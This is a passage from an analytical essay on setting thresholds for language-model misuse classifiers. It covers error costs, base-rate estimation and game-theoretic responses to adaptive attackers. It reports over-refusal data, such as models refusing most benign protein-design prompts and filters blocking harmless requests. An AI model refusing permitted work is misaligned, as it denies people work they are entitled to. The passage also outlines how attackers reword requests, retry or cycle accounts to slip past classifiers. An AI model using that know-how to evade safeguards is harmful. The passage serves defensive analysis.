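These savings are calculated for ideal attackers who know the defender's plan and respond perfectly. The plans also produce far more false positives than a language model provider could accept. An FPR of nearly 0.8 for 13.5% of the time would by itself flag almost 11% of legitimate traffic. For the invented provider, that is about a million exchanges a day, compared with 10,000 at T3.

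### Why filling a dent in the ROC curve can mislead

The hull rules out T2 in favour of a mix of T1 and T3. Lisý and colleagues object that T2 and the mix invite different attacks. Attackers who know T2 is in use will send attacks that score just below it, while attackers facing the mix will aim just below T1 or T3. The average TPR is measured on the attacks in the test set, which may not resemble either kind.

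To see how much this can matter, suppose the invented provider faces 100 attackers a day who respond to its threshold, and no other misuse. An attacker gains 10 from an attack that scores just below T1, 5 from one just below T2, and 4 from one just below T3. As before, he loses 2 if detected. Each unit an attacker gains harms the provider as much as 20 false positives.

| Provider's plan | Attack sent | Cost of successful attacks | False positives | Total daily cost |
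|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Just below T1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| T2 | Just below T2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| T3 | Just below T3 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| T1 for 62.5%, T3 for 37.5% | Just below T1 | 12,500 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| T1 for 50%, T3 for 50% | Just below T3 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| T1 for 50%, T2 for 36%, T3 for 14% | Just below T3 | 8,000 | 4,200 | 12,200 |

The fourth plan, which fills the dent in the ROC curve, costs more than T2. It uses T3 too rarely to discourage the strongest attack, which gets through 62.5% of the time. If the penalty for detection were above 6 instead of 2, the same plan would lead attackers to choose the weakest attack and would cost 13,000, less than T2. Whether T2 should be ruled out, as the hull implies, therefore depends on the attacker's payoffs, which an ROC plot does not show.

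Two results from the ordinary analysis therefore fail here. T2 now has the lowest expected cost of any single threshold, which was impossible at any cost ratio or base rate when attacks were fixed. Mixing thresholds lowers the expected cost further, although the ordinary analysis never required mixing to minimise it.

However, both results hold again if enough of the misuse does not respond to the threshold. If we add the running example's usual 100 harmful exchanges a day, with R at 1,000, the total cost is 38,000 for T3, compared with 57,000 for T2 and at least 49,000 for each of the mixes in the table. A provider can keep using the hull if most misuse of its system comes from people who are careless, impulsive or unaware of the classifier, but should treat the hull as a first approximation if it faces skilled attackers who test the system.

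### Whether decision analysis can handle attackers

Allowing for attackers' responses may not require game theory. In *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) reply that Cavusoglu and Raghunathan tested a naive version of decision theory. Van Binsbergen and Marx prove that when one side moves first and the other has a single best response to each move, the first mover can enter that response in an ordinary decision tree and get the same answer as by solving the game.

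This reply suits a provider that sets its threshold before attackers act. Instead of one base rate, it needs an estimate of misuse for each threshold:

daily cost = harmful exchanges expected at that threshold × (1 − TPR) × R + false positives

Suppose R is 200. If misuse stays at 100 exchanges a day, the cost is 12,000 at T1 and 14,000 at T3. If moving from T1 to T3 drives away more than half of the attempts, T3 has the lower cost. So the provider can judge whether a drop that large is plausible without working out what each attacker wants. But it should count only the harm that disappears, because some of those attackers may move to another company's model.

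Van Binsbergen and Marx accept that decision trees are harder to use when both sides choose at once and have reason to be unpredictable. In their standard example, a firm can pay to inspect a worker, who can work or shirk. Suppose the wage is 100, the worker values the effort of working at 40, and an inspection costs the firm 10. In equilibrium, the firm inspects 40% of the time and the worker shirks 10% of the time. To find this equilibrium, an analyst has to draw a tree for each side and adjust them in turn until they agree, which may never happen. If the firm can commit to inspecting slightly more than 40% of the time, the worker always works and the problem becomes an ordinary decision again.

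Commitment benefits a provider only if attackers believe it. The provider might announce that it sometimes uses a lower threshold, or ban enough accounts for word to spread. Secret randomisation cannot deter attackers until they learn about it from experience.

### Scoring attacks by what they are worth

Lisý and colleagues take the classifier as given and choose only its threshold. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender choose any rule for sorting attacks from normal behaviour. They find that the defender should randomise, and that it does no worse by using only thresholds on how much an attacker would gain from the behaviour. The attacker mostly imitates normal behaviour, but only the kinds that bring him the largest rewards.

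Their model assumes that an attacker keeps his reward even when caught. They consider this reasonable for a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it, but not for a spam filter, since nobody reads a blocked message. By the same reasoning, the model fits account bans that follow a harmful answer better than it fits a classifier that blocks the answer.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, remove that assumption and allow for several types of attacker, when the defender doesn't know which type it faces. The defender first decides the most that each type should be able to gain on average. For a single type, it then flags each kind of attack with this probability, or never if the result is negative:

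(gain if undetected − gain allowed) ÷ (gain if undetected + loss if detected)

In the example with T1, T2 and T3, suppose the provider allows attackers an average gain of 4. It should flag the attack worth 10 half the time, the attack worth 5 one time in seven, and the attack worth 4 never. The last plan in the table does this. Each attack then gives the attacker an average gain of 4, so he has no reason to send a stronger one.

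Roussillon and Loiseau prove that a defender can learn a good rule of this kind from labelled data, without first estimating how common each type of attacker is. They illustrate it with 284,807 card transactions, replacing the real frauds with an idealised attacker who gains the amount of any transaction that gets through. The rule flags €700 transactions about 90% of the time if wrongly blocking a payment costs the bank 0.6% of the payment's value, and about 10% of the time if it costs 7.4%.

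The defender still has to know what each type of attacker would gain from each kind of attack. Because the model holds the share of attacks fixed, it covers attackers who change their methods but not those who give up.

If a provider has several products, attackers can choose the least protected one. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a defender with a detector on each of several computer systems. In their numerical examples, setting the thresholds together gave lower losses than setting each one separately. They also prove that with the best thresholds, every system is part of at least one of the attacker's best attacks. Otherwise, the defender could raise the threshold on a system that attackers had no reason to target, and reduce false positives at no risk. A provider that blocks strictly in its chat app but loosely in its developer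 interface may be annoying chat users for little benefit.

### How well the argument fits language models

The case for randomising depends on more effective attacks looking more suspicious. This is true of some misuse of language models. Someone who generates spam or fraudulent messages in bulk can slow down to avoid attention, but then sends fewer of them. But a person who wants one dangerous answer can reword the request, spread it over a conversation or hide it in a document. Majumdar and Chavan point out that an attack on an AI system can depend on wording, earlier conversation, retrieved content and the tools the model can use. If rewording lowers the score without making the answer less useful, a lower threshold does not force the attacker to settle for less and may only make him search for longer.

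The case for randomising is weaker still if attackers lose little by retrying. In the two-threshold example, an attacker who can repeat the strong attack until it succeeds, losing 2 for each failure, will prefer the weak attack only if the defender uses the low threshold at least 5/7 of the time. The defender's loss is then about 9.3, barely below the 10 it loses without randomising. If the attacker loses nothing by failing, no mix of thresholds will discourage the strong attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises designers of machine learning defences to avoid randomness whenever possible, partly for this reason.

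A provider could randomly draw a threshold for each account and keep it for a month, so that retrying a request doesn't draw a new one. But an attacker who got through once would then know that his account had a lenient threshold, and an attacker with many accounts could keep trying them to find a lenient one.

Raising the penalty for detection looks more promising. If the penalty for a failed attempt is 10 instead of 2, the operator needs the low threshold only a third of the time against an attacker who retries. Account bans and identity checks raise the penalty and, unlike a lower threshold, can do this without flagging more legitimate exchanges. But a wrongful ban does more harm than a wrongful refusal, so a ban needs stronger evidence.

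Randomness may work better for choosing what people review. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose that AI companies assign scarce reviewers using the kind of game-theoretic model that the US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles airport have used to plan patrols. An attacker learns much less from a later, unseen review than from an immediate refusal, so retrying helps him less. Kim and colleagues mainly discuss auditing training data, testing models and assigning models to tasks, and they say that estimating payoffs and attackers' behaviour from limited data remains unsolved.

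One way to estimate attackers' payoffs is to measure how long evasion takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, have a red team try to get answers to a set of harmful requests and record how long each member spends getting round the safeguards. The developer also tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. It then compares the total with experts' estimates of how long attackers are willing to spend. In the simplest case, an attacker who has ten weeks and loses four to the safeguards makes only as much progress as he would have made in six weeks with an unguarded model.

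A provider could repeat this exercise at T3 and T4 to see how much more time an attacker needs under the lower threshold. This figure would be much more useful than a guess at the attacker's payoff in abstract units. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and it assumes a fixed number of attempts each year. It can therefore estimate how many attempts a threshold would defeat, but not how many people it would deter from trying.

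## Whether the costs of the two errors can be stated

Minimising expected cost requires a value for R, and the alternatives require similar judgements. A false positive cap implies a cost for a miss, minimax regret requires R or a range for it, and the game-theoretic models require an estimate of how much a successful attack harms the defender. The harm from false positives is easier to estimate credibly than the harm from misses, because a provider can study its false positives every day but may never see its worst misses.

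### What a false positive costs

Ulvila and Gaffney divide the cost of a false alarm in intrusion detection into the responder's time and slower service for users during the investigation, both of which depend on the response.

When a classifier wrongly flags a question to a language model, the user's main loss is often the answer. But when a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the older Opus 5 answers it, as Constantin explains in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user then loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for a school exercise and large for a hard research question. The loss is probably greater if users don't know about the switch, because they may rely on the weaker answer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to make Fable 5's safeguards against frontier AI development visible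 to users, and quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

A false positive can make an agent lose much more than one answer. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline ends the whole run. Suppose a classifier checks each step of a 50-step run. If false positives are independent, an FPR of 0.1% (T3 in the running example) interrupts about 5% of legitimate runs, and an FPR of 2% (T5) interrupts about 64%. Real false positives probably cluster because every step of a run concerns the same topic, so some researchers would rarely have a problem and others would never finish a run.

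If people review flags, each flag also takes staff time, which comes to $2 at two minutes per flag and $60 an hour. Lost customers are another cost. Joseph Perla, whose company's users work with Claude, said they were looking to rely on it less, partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### How much legitimate work filters block

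In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a tutorial on the recent history of bomb technology.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
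| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 (a general reasoning model used as a filter) | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that developers tend to tune filters to catch as much harm as possible. PromptGuard, which flagged everything, is an extreme case, but OpenAI's filter and InjecGuard miss a lot of harm, so the pattern is far from universal. The filters date from 2025 or earlier. The harmless prompts are also much harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the rates better reflect the burden on historians, journalists and security staff than on the average user.

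In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues compared 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in sets of three that pose the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts outright. Since a third of the prompts concern ordinary human proteins, the strictest model must have refused at least 84% of those.

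Some of this variation may be reasonable, because a weaker model's answer gives an attacker less help. But some refusals added no safety. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR, to measure how well a model separates risky prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on J than earlier versions and detected no more of the riskiest prompts.

The burden of extra false positives also falls unevenly, mostly on people who work in security, although everyone benefits from the attacks caught. When Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5, the share of automated red-team attacks missed by the probe they used most fell from 70% to 42%. Its false positive rate rose by only half a percentage point on ordinary short prompts, but from 1.6% to 11.5% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. These last two figures are consistent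 with 1 and 7 conversations out of 61, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

### What a miss costs

Most missed exchanges do no harm, because the person was curious, gave up or could have found the answer in a textbook. The average cost of a miss can be written as:

**cost of a miss = chance of a serious attempt × increase in the chance of success × damage if the attempt succeeds**

The increase is relative to what the person could have done without the answer. Anthropic's public case for strict biology safeguards is about this increase. According to Constantin, the company found in testing that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", with capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That is a good reason to think the increase is not negligible, but it doesn't quantify it.

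Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who send harmful questions about pathogens are making a serious attempt, an answer raises their chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack does $10 billion of damage. A miss then costs $1,000 on average. If a false positive costs $1, R is 1,000.

Each of the first three figures is a guess. If all three were three times too high, R would be 37, and the invented provider should switch its classifier off. If all three were three times too low, R would be 27,000, and the provider should use T5. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent and usually no larger than threefold, R will usually lie between about 150 and 6,700.

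Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, offer a more careful way to estimate this harm. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the average chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without the AI assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, and how long people would persist. An attempt counts only if a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on it. Tests of the model's abilities show how much it would speed up the work without safeguards, and red teaming shows how much of that speedup the safeguards remove.

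This gives the risk for a whole deployment in a year, so a provider can compare two thresholds without estimating R or the base rate separately. T4 flags 40,000 more legitimate exchanges a day than T3, or 14.6 million a year. At $1 each, T4 is worth using if it lowers the expected annual damage by more than $14.6 million. For an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, T4 would have to lower the annual probability by about 1 in 700. Experts may disagree about whether it would, but they can debate that more easily than a bare ratio.

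Clymer and colleagues warn that their approach works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are many ways to cause it. They also warn that very cautious estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

The cost of a miss also depends on how quickly the provider repairs its safeguards. A miss that reveals a reusable jailbreak leads to more misses and more damage until the provider fixes it. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, which used illustrative figures, a universal jailbreak took three months to push annual risk above the developer's limit, because novices take a long time to complete a project. A provider that reliably repairs its safeguards within a month can therefore assign a lower cost to each miss.

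### Why past losses are a poor guide

An average cost estimated from past misses can be badly wrong when a few misses cause most of the harm. Suppose nearly every miss costs $10, but 1 in 100,000 costs $100 million. The true average is about $1,010. A provider that investigated 10,000 past misses would have a 90% chance of finding no disaster among them, in which case it would estimate the average at $10. If false positives cost $1 each, it would then set R at 10 and switch its classifier off, when it should use T3.

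Incentives also favour a low R. The administrator in Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis protects an organisation that suffers from both kinds of error. An AI company loses customers through false positives, but other people suffer most of the harm when its classifier misses a bioweapons question. If the company counts only its own losses, it will choose an R that is too low for everyone else.

### Prompt injection and what the agent can do

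Costs are easier to state for prompt injection, because an agent's permissions limit the damage. Suppose an agent can spend up to $200 without asking its user, and a false alarm costs the user 50 cents' worth of delay. For a fraudulent payment, R (the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm) is then at most 400.

At the running example's base rate, T3 is the best threshold when R is 400. If the agent can only summarise public web pages and a misleading summary costs $5, R is 10 and the classifier isn't worth running. If the agent can administer a company's servers and a hijacking costs $50,000, R is 100,000 and T5 is best. The same classifier on the same web pages therefore needs different thresholds for different agents. The developer can also lower the cost of a miss, for instance by requiring the user to approve any payment over $20.

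Ulvila and Gaffney's advice on estimating costs suits these cases well. They suggest going through the steps of responding to an alarm, using industry surveys for a rough range of losses, and relying on the organisation's own records where possible. They also note that companies are reluctant to share such figures. An AI provider may therefore have to ask its business customers to set R themselves.

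### Published weights and hidden ones

Unusually, Kramár and colleagues publish their error weights and explain them. They want flags on ordinary prompts to be very rare, but can accept occasional flags on security questions that resemble attacks.

The weights of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 2 on those among security questions apply to error rates, so how much each false positive counts depends on how common each kind of prompt is. A blocked security engineer doesn't necessarily count 25 times less than another blocked user. If ordinary prompts are 25 times as common as these security questions, each false positive counts the same. If they are 1,000 times as common, a false positive on a security question counts 40 times as much as one on an ordinary prompt. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth without the traffic figures.

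Many developers choose a threshold by maximising a standard score, without stating the cost ratio this implies. Youden's J weights the true-positive and false-positive rates equally, so maximising it implies a cost ratio R equal to the number of legitimate items per harmful one. R is therefore 1 on a balanced test set and about 100,000 on the invented provider's traffic.

The F-score's implied R, given earlier as (1 + β²) ÷ F − 1, follows from the score's definition:

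F = (1 + β²) × harmful items flagged ÷ (β² × all harmful items + all items flagged)

Flagging one more item, with probability p of being harmful, adds (1 + β²) × p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises the score only if (1 + β²) × p is greater than the score so far. With calibrated probabilities, the best cutoff is therefore:

**probability cutoff = highest F ÷ (1 + β²)**

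Setting this equal to the cost minimiser's cutoff, 1 ÷ (1 + R), gives the implied R.

*AlignTree* sets β at 0.2 to favour precision and avoid excessive refusals. In a test on one model, its precision was 98.96%. A β this low keeps the F-score close to precision, so the F-score was probably about 0.99, which implies an R of about 0.05. At that ratio, wrongly blocking one harmless prompt counts as much as missing about 20 harmful ones. Few people would choose this ratio for a jailbreak detector if asked directly. The ratio matters little on a test set where the classifier makes very few errors of either kind, but it is a poor basis for setting a threshold on live traffic.

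With β at 0.2, the invented provider's implied R varies even more with the test set than it did with β at 1:

| Share of test items that are harmful | Threshold with the highest F-score | Probability cutoff | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | T4 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 | T3 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | T1 | 89% | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | T1 | 2.4% | 40 |

The implied R varies 800-fold across the rows, even though the developer's view of misuse is the same in all of them. A team that prefers F-scores should at least calculate the implied R and consider whether that value is believable.

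### Separate thresholds for different harms, responses and users

A provider doesn't have to find one R for everything. Suppose that 5 of the invented provider's 100 daily harmful exchanges concern biological weapons, with an R of 20,000, and the other 95 are fraud and spam, with an R of 100. The average R is 1,095, so the best single threshold is T3. Now suppose 100,000 of the legitimate exchanges are about biology, and the classifier works equally well on every topic. With a separate threshold for each category, the provider would use T5 for biology and T1 for everything else:

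| | T3 for everything | T5 for biology, T1 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of missed biological misuse | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of other missed misuse | 1,900 | 4,750 |
| Legitimate biology exchanges flagged | 100 | 2,000 |
| Other legitimate exchanges flagged | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Total daily cost | 31,900 | 13,730 |

The total cost and the number of false positives both fall by more than half, but biologists are 20 times as likely to have a legitimate request blocked. The plan also relies on sorting requests into the right category, which attackers will try to prevent. Constantin reports Anthropic's warning that bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. Even honest requests are hard to sort, since developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

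Different responses also justify different thresholds. *AlignTree* describes a plan to add a lower "suspicious" threshold for prompts that deserve further analysis but not immediate rejection. Falling back to a weaker model is between refusing and answering. If a fallback does a tenth as much harm to a legitimate user as a refusal, and prevents 90% of the harm from misuse, the effective R is nine times as high. A provider with an R of 1,000 for refusals should use an R of 9,000 for fallbacks, which moves it from T3 to T4. If the weaker model helps attackers almost as much as the stronger one does, the fallback prevents little harm and the higher R is not justified.

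Thresholds can also depend on the user. OpenAI makes its model refuse more cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, while trusted access programs relax safeguards for people the provider has vetted. Anthropic controls access to whole models in this way. According to Axios, it restricted access to Mythos 5, launched alongside Fable 5 in June 2026, partly because of the model's advanced cyber abilities.

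Vetting could make a large difference in biology. Anthropic's update in August 2026 still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, so many of the researchers with the most to gain from Fable 5 remained blocked. If vetting reduced the base rate of biological misuse among approved researchers to 1 in 10 million and R stayed at 20,000, the best threshold for them would be T1, and the system would refuse 0.02% of their legitimate requests instead of 2%. If stolen accounts or dishonest insiders raised the base rate to 1 in 100,000, the best threshold would be T4. The value of vetting therefore depends on whom the provider approves, how well it checks their identities and how well it protects their accounts.

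### How precise the ratio has to be

In the running example, any R from 267 to 5,000 leads to T3. A provider that would refuse 267 more legitimate requests to stop one more harmful one, but would not refuse 5,000 more, can therefore choose T3 without estimating R more exactly.

The earlier estimate for pathogen questions, with R usually between 150 and 6,700, is a little too wide for that, but most of the range still leads to T3. Choosing T3 wrongly also raises the cost only modestly, by 37% over T1 if R is really 150 and by 10% over T4 if R is 6,700. The objection that nobody can state R exactly is therefore weak for fraud, spam and most prompt injection, where losses are frequent enough to study or have a known limit.

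The objections are much stronger for catastrophic misuse. If each of the three guesses behind the cost of a miss could easily be wrong by a factor of 30, R could be anywhere from about 3 to 360,000, even allowing for errors partly cancelling out. Depending on where R falls in that range, the best choice could be anything from flagging nothing to T5, and averaging would only hide the disagreement.

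Anthropic dealt with this uncertainty by starting strict and relaxing its safeguards later. It told Axios in June that it was being conservative at first and working to improve. By September, in addition to the cut in biology fallbacks, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Starting strict makes sense when blocking a legitimate request annoys the user but missing a dangerous one could be irreversible. But to decide when to stop relaxing its safeguards, the company still needs at least a rough view of how many researchers it would accept blocking to prevent one step towards a weapon.

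## Whether the base rate of misuse can be known and tracked

The base rate matters as much as R in choosing the threshold with the lowest expected loss. The provider's logs record what the classifier flagged, which can be very different from what users were trying to do. This makes the base rate harder to estimate, though it should be easier to estimate than R because the evidence is in the provider's own traffic.

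### What developers publish

OpenAI's figures come closest to a base rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a model grade random samples of ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their unit is the assistant turn, meaning one reply from the model. For four successive models, they found these numbers of policy-breaking replies per 100,000:

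| Kind of reply | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |

For GPT-5.4, the two kinds of wrongdoing add up to about 1 reply in 3,700, which is 27 times the base rate in the running example. Attempts must have been more common, because the figures leave out every request that the model refused. The figures depend on the model as well as its users. Help with violent wrongdoing more than halved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, perhaps only because the newer model refused more often.

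The sample leaves out business accounts, the developer interface and the coding product Codex. None of the 20 categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a provider most needs to know the base rate. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimates similar rates for the model on its own and expects the actual rates to be lower because other safeguards are also in place.

Anthropic counts the accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

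Threat reports count whole operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions more than 40 networks since February 2024, but not how many messages they sent. Anthropic notes that the case studies in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) "aren't typical misuse". Such reports help readers learn what skilled attackers do, but not how often they do it. A provider may also see only part of an operation, since attackers may use different AI models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

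### Why flags and bans are not base rates

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, but misuse may not have risen as much. The company also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and it may have become better at finding offenders. Without the total number of accounts, nobody outside the company can calculate the share of accounts banned.

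Appeals are a poor measure of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The share of wrongful bans is probably between those two percentages, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Counting accounts can also give a very different result from counting conversations. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts to train a rival model. That many accounts would be about 0.2% of those Anthropic banned in the same half-year, but they averaged more than 1,100 conversations each. Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing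 distillation attacks* describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

Some misuse is visible only across several messages or conversations. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. To set a threshold, a provider therefore needs the base rate for the unit its classifier scores, such as a message or a conversation.

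Flag counts also include false positives and leave out misses. If the invented provider moved from T3 to T5, its daily flags would rise from about 10,000 to about 200,000 with no change in misuse. Retraining the classifier can also lower the count without a change in misuse. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by changing the classifier, and a naive reader of the logs would have mistaken this for a sharp drop in biological misuse.

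Flags can also have innocent explanations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the traffic of about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Anthropic later searched that traffic with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. Sonnet 5 may have missed some misuse, and contractors are not typical users, so the true rate among the public could be much higher.

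### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

If the provider knows its classifier's error rates, it can try to correct the flag rate for them. Flags come from the harmful exchanges that the classifier catches and the legitimate ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Rearranging this gives an estimator that epidemiologists also use, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

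**base rate = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)**

At T3, the flag rate is 0.00100799, so the estimate is 0.00000799 ÷ 0.799, or 0.00001. This is correct, but it depends on the difference between two almost equal numbers, the flag rate and the measured FPR. If the FPR on live traffic is 0.00101, which is 1% higher than the team measured, the estimate rises by 0.00001 ÷ 0.799, or 0.0000125. That increase is larger than the true base rate of 0.00001. If the FPR is 1% lower, the estimate is negative.

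Measuring an FPR of 0.001 to within about 1% of its value takes around 10 million labelled legitimate exchanges. A team that had labelled 10 million random exchanges wouldn't need the estimator, because it would already have found about 100 harmful ones.

A stricter threshold helps because the estimator is most reliable where TPR is largest relative to FPR. At T1, a 1% error in the FPR shifts the estimate by 0.000004, or 40% of the true base rate. At T5, the same error shifts it by more than 20 times the true base rate. The estimator also works well when misuse is common. If 1 exchange in 100 were harmful, a 1% error in the FPR at T3 would hardly matter.

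The flag rate is somewhat better for spotting changes, because a constant error in the FPR cancels out when the provider compares one day with another. But T3's daily flags vary by about 100 through chance alone, and a doubling of misuse would add only 80. A tenfold rise would add about 720, more than chance would explain, but so would a 7% rise in the FPR, which an exam season or a disease outbreak in the news could easily cause.

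### Reading a sample

The most direct method is to label a random sample of traffic. It assumes only that the labels are correct and that the sample represents the traffic, but it needs many labels. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that an event must have a true rate of about 0.003% for a sample of 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The invented provider's base rate is a third of that, so a sample of 100,000 exchanges would contain no misuse 37% of the time. To estimate the base rate to within about 20%, the provider would need about 25 harmful examples, and so about 2.5 million labelled exchanges, which would take about 83,000 hours to read at two minutes each.

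A model can do the labelling, as it did for Williams and colleagues, but it makes mistakes too. If it wrongly labelled even 1 legitimate exchange in 100,000 as harmful, the estimate would double. People would therefore have to check the exchanges it labelled harmful.

Reading only flagged exchanges is much cheaper. It gives the provider the precision, from which the base rate follows:

**base rate = flag rate × precision ÷ TPR**

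If the provider's reviewers read 5,000 of T3's flags, they would find about 40 harmful exchanges, enough to estimate the precision to within about 16%. This method avoids the subtraction, so the provider doesn't need to know T3's FPR, but it does need reliable reviewers. If they mistook 1 in 500 of the legitimate exchanges for misuse, they would add about 10 false cases to the 40 real ones and overestimate the base rate by a quarter.

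The method also relies on a TPR measured on test attacks. If the classifier catches 80% of test attacks but only 40% of real misuse, the true base rate is twice the estimate. A twofold error is usually tolerable when choosing a threshold, and is much smaller than the errors the flag-rate estimator can produce.

In principle, a provider can drop the assumption about TPR by sampling from all exchanges, but at a higher rate from high-scoring ones. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest skewing the sample towards rare failures and then correcting for the skew. The correction weights each harmful exchange by the number of exchanges it represents.

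Suppose the provider's reviewers read 4,000 of the 10,080 exchanges that T3 flags and 1,000 of the roughly 9.99 million that it passes. They find about 32 harmful exchanges in the flagged sample. Each represents about 2.5 flagged exchanges, which gives an estimate of 80 harmful ones. They will almost certainly find none in the passed sample, but even then the 95% upper bound on missed harmful exchanges is about 30,000 a day. If they happened to find one, it would count for 9,990, and the estimated total would jump from 80 to about 10,000. Weighted sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the misuse that the classifier scores highly, but a very poor estimate of what it misses.

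### Prior-shift methods and correcting the scores

Prior-shift methods can estimate a new base rate (the "prior") without new labels. They assume that the mix of harmful and legitimate exchanges has changed but that the exchanges within each group have not, so each group must receive the same spread of scores as before.

In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed a method that compares how often a classifier gives each label on new data with its error rates on old data. For two classes, it reduces to the flag-rate estimator and has the same weakness.

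An earlier method, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, uses all the scores instead of a single threshold. It needs calibrated probabilities and a way to correct them for a different base rate. With odds defined as a probability divided by one minus that probability, the correction is:

**corrected odds = original odds × (deployment odds of misuse ÷ training odds of misuse)**

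For example, suppose 10% of the training data is harmful and a classifier gives an exchange a 99% probability of harm. The original odds are 99 and the training odds are 1/9. If 1 live exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the corrected odds are about 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. If misuse becomes ten times as common, the probability rises to about 8%.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so it only moves the threshold. When R is 1,000, the cutoff is a corrected probability of about 0.1%. That cutoff corresponds to 92% on the classifier's original scale if 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and 53% if 1 in 10,000 is.

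Saerens and colleagues start with a guess at the base rate, correct every probability for it, and use the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess. They repeat this until the guess stops changing.

Using more of the scores improves the estimate, but not enough. Suppose the method used only which of the running example's thresholds each exchange had passed. If legitimate exchanges were 1% more likely to pass each threshold than the team had measured, the estimate would be about 70% too high. The assumption behind prior-shift methods is also doubtful here, because attackers change their methods and legitimate users change their topics. While misuse is this rare, a provider would do better to spend a few days reading flagged exchanges than to rely on these methods.

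### B-ROC curves

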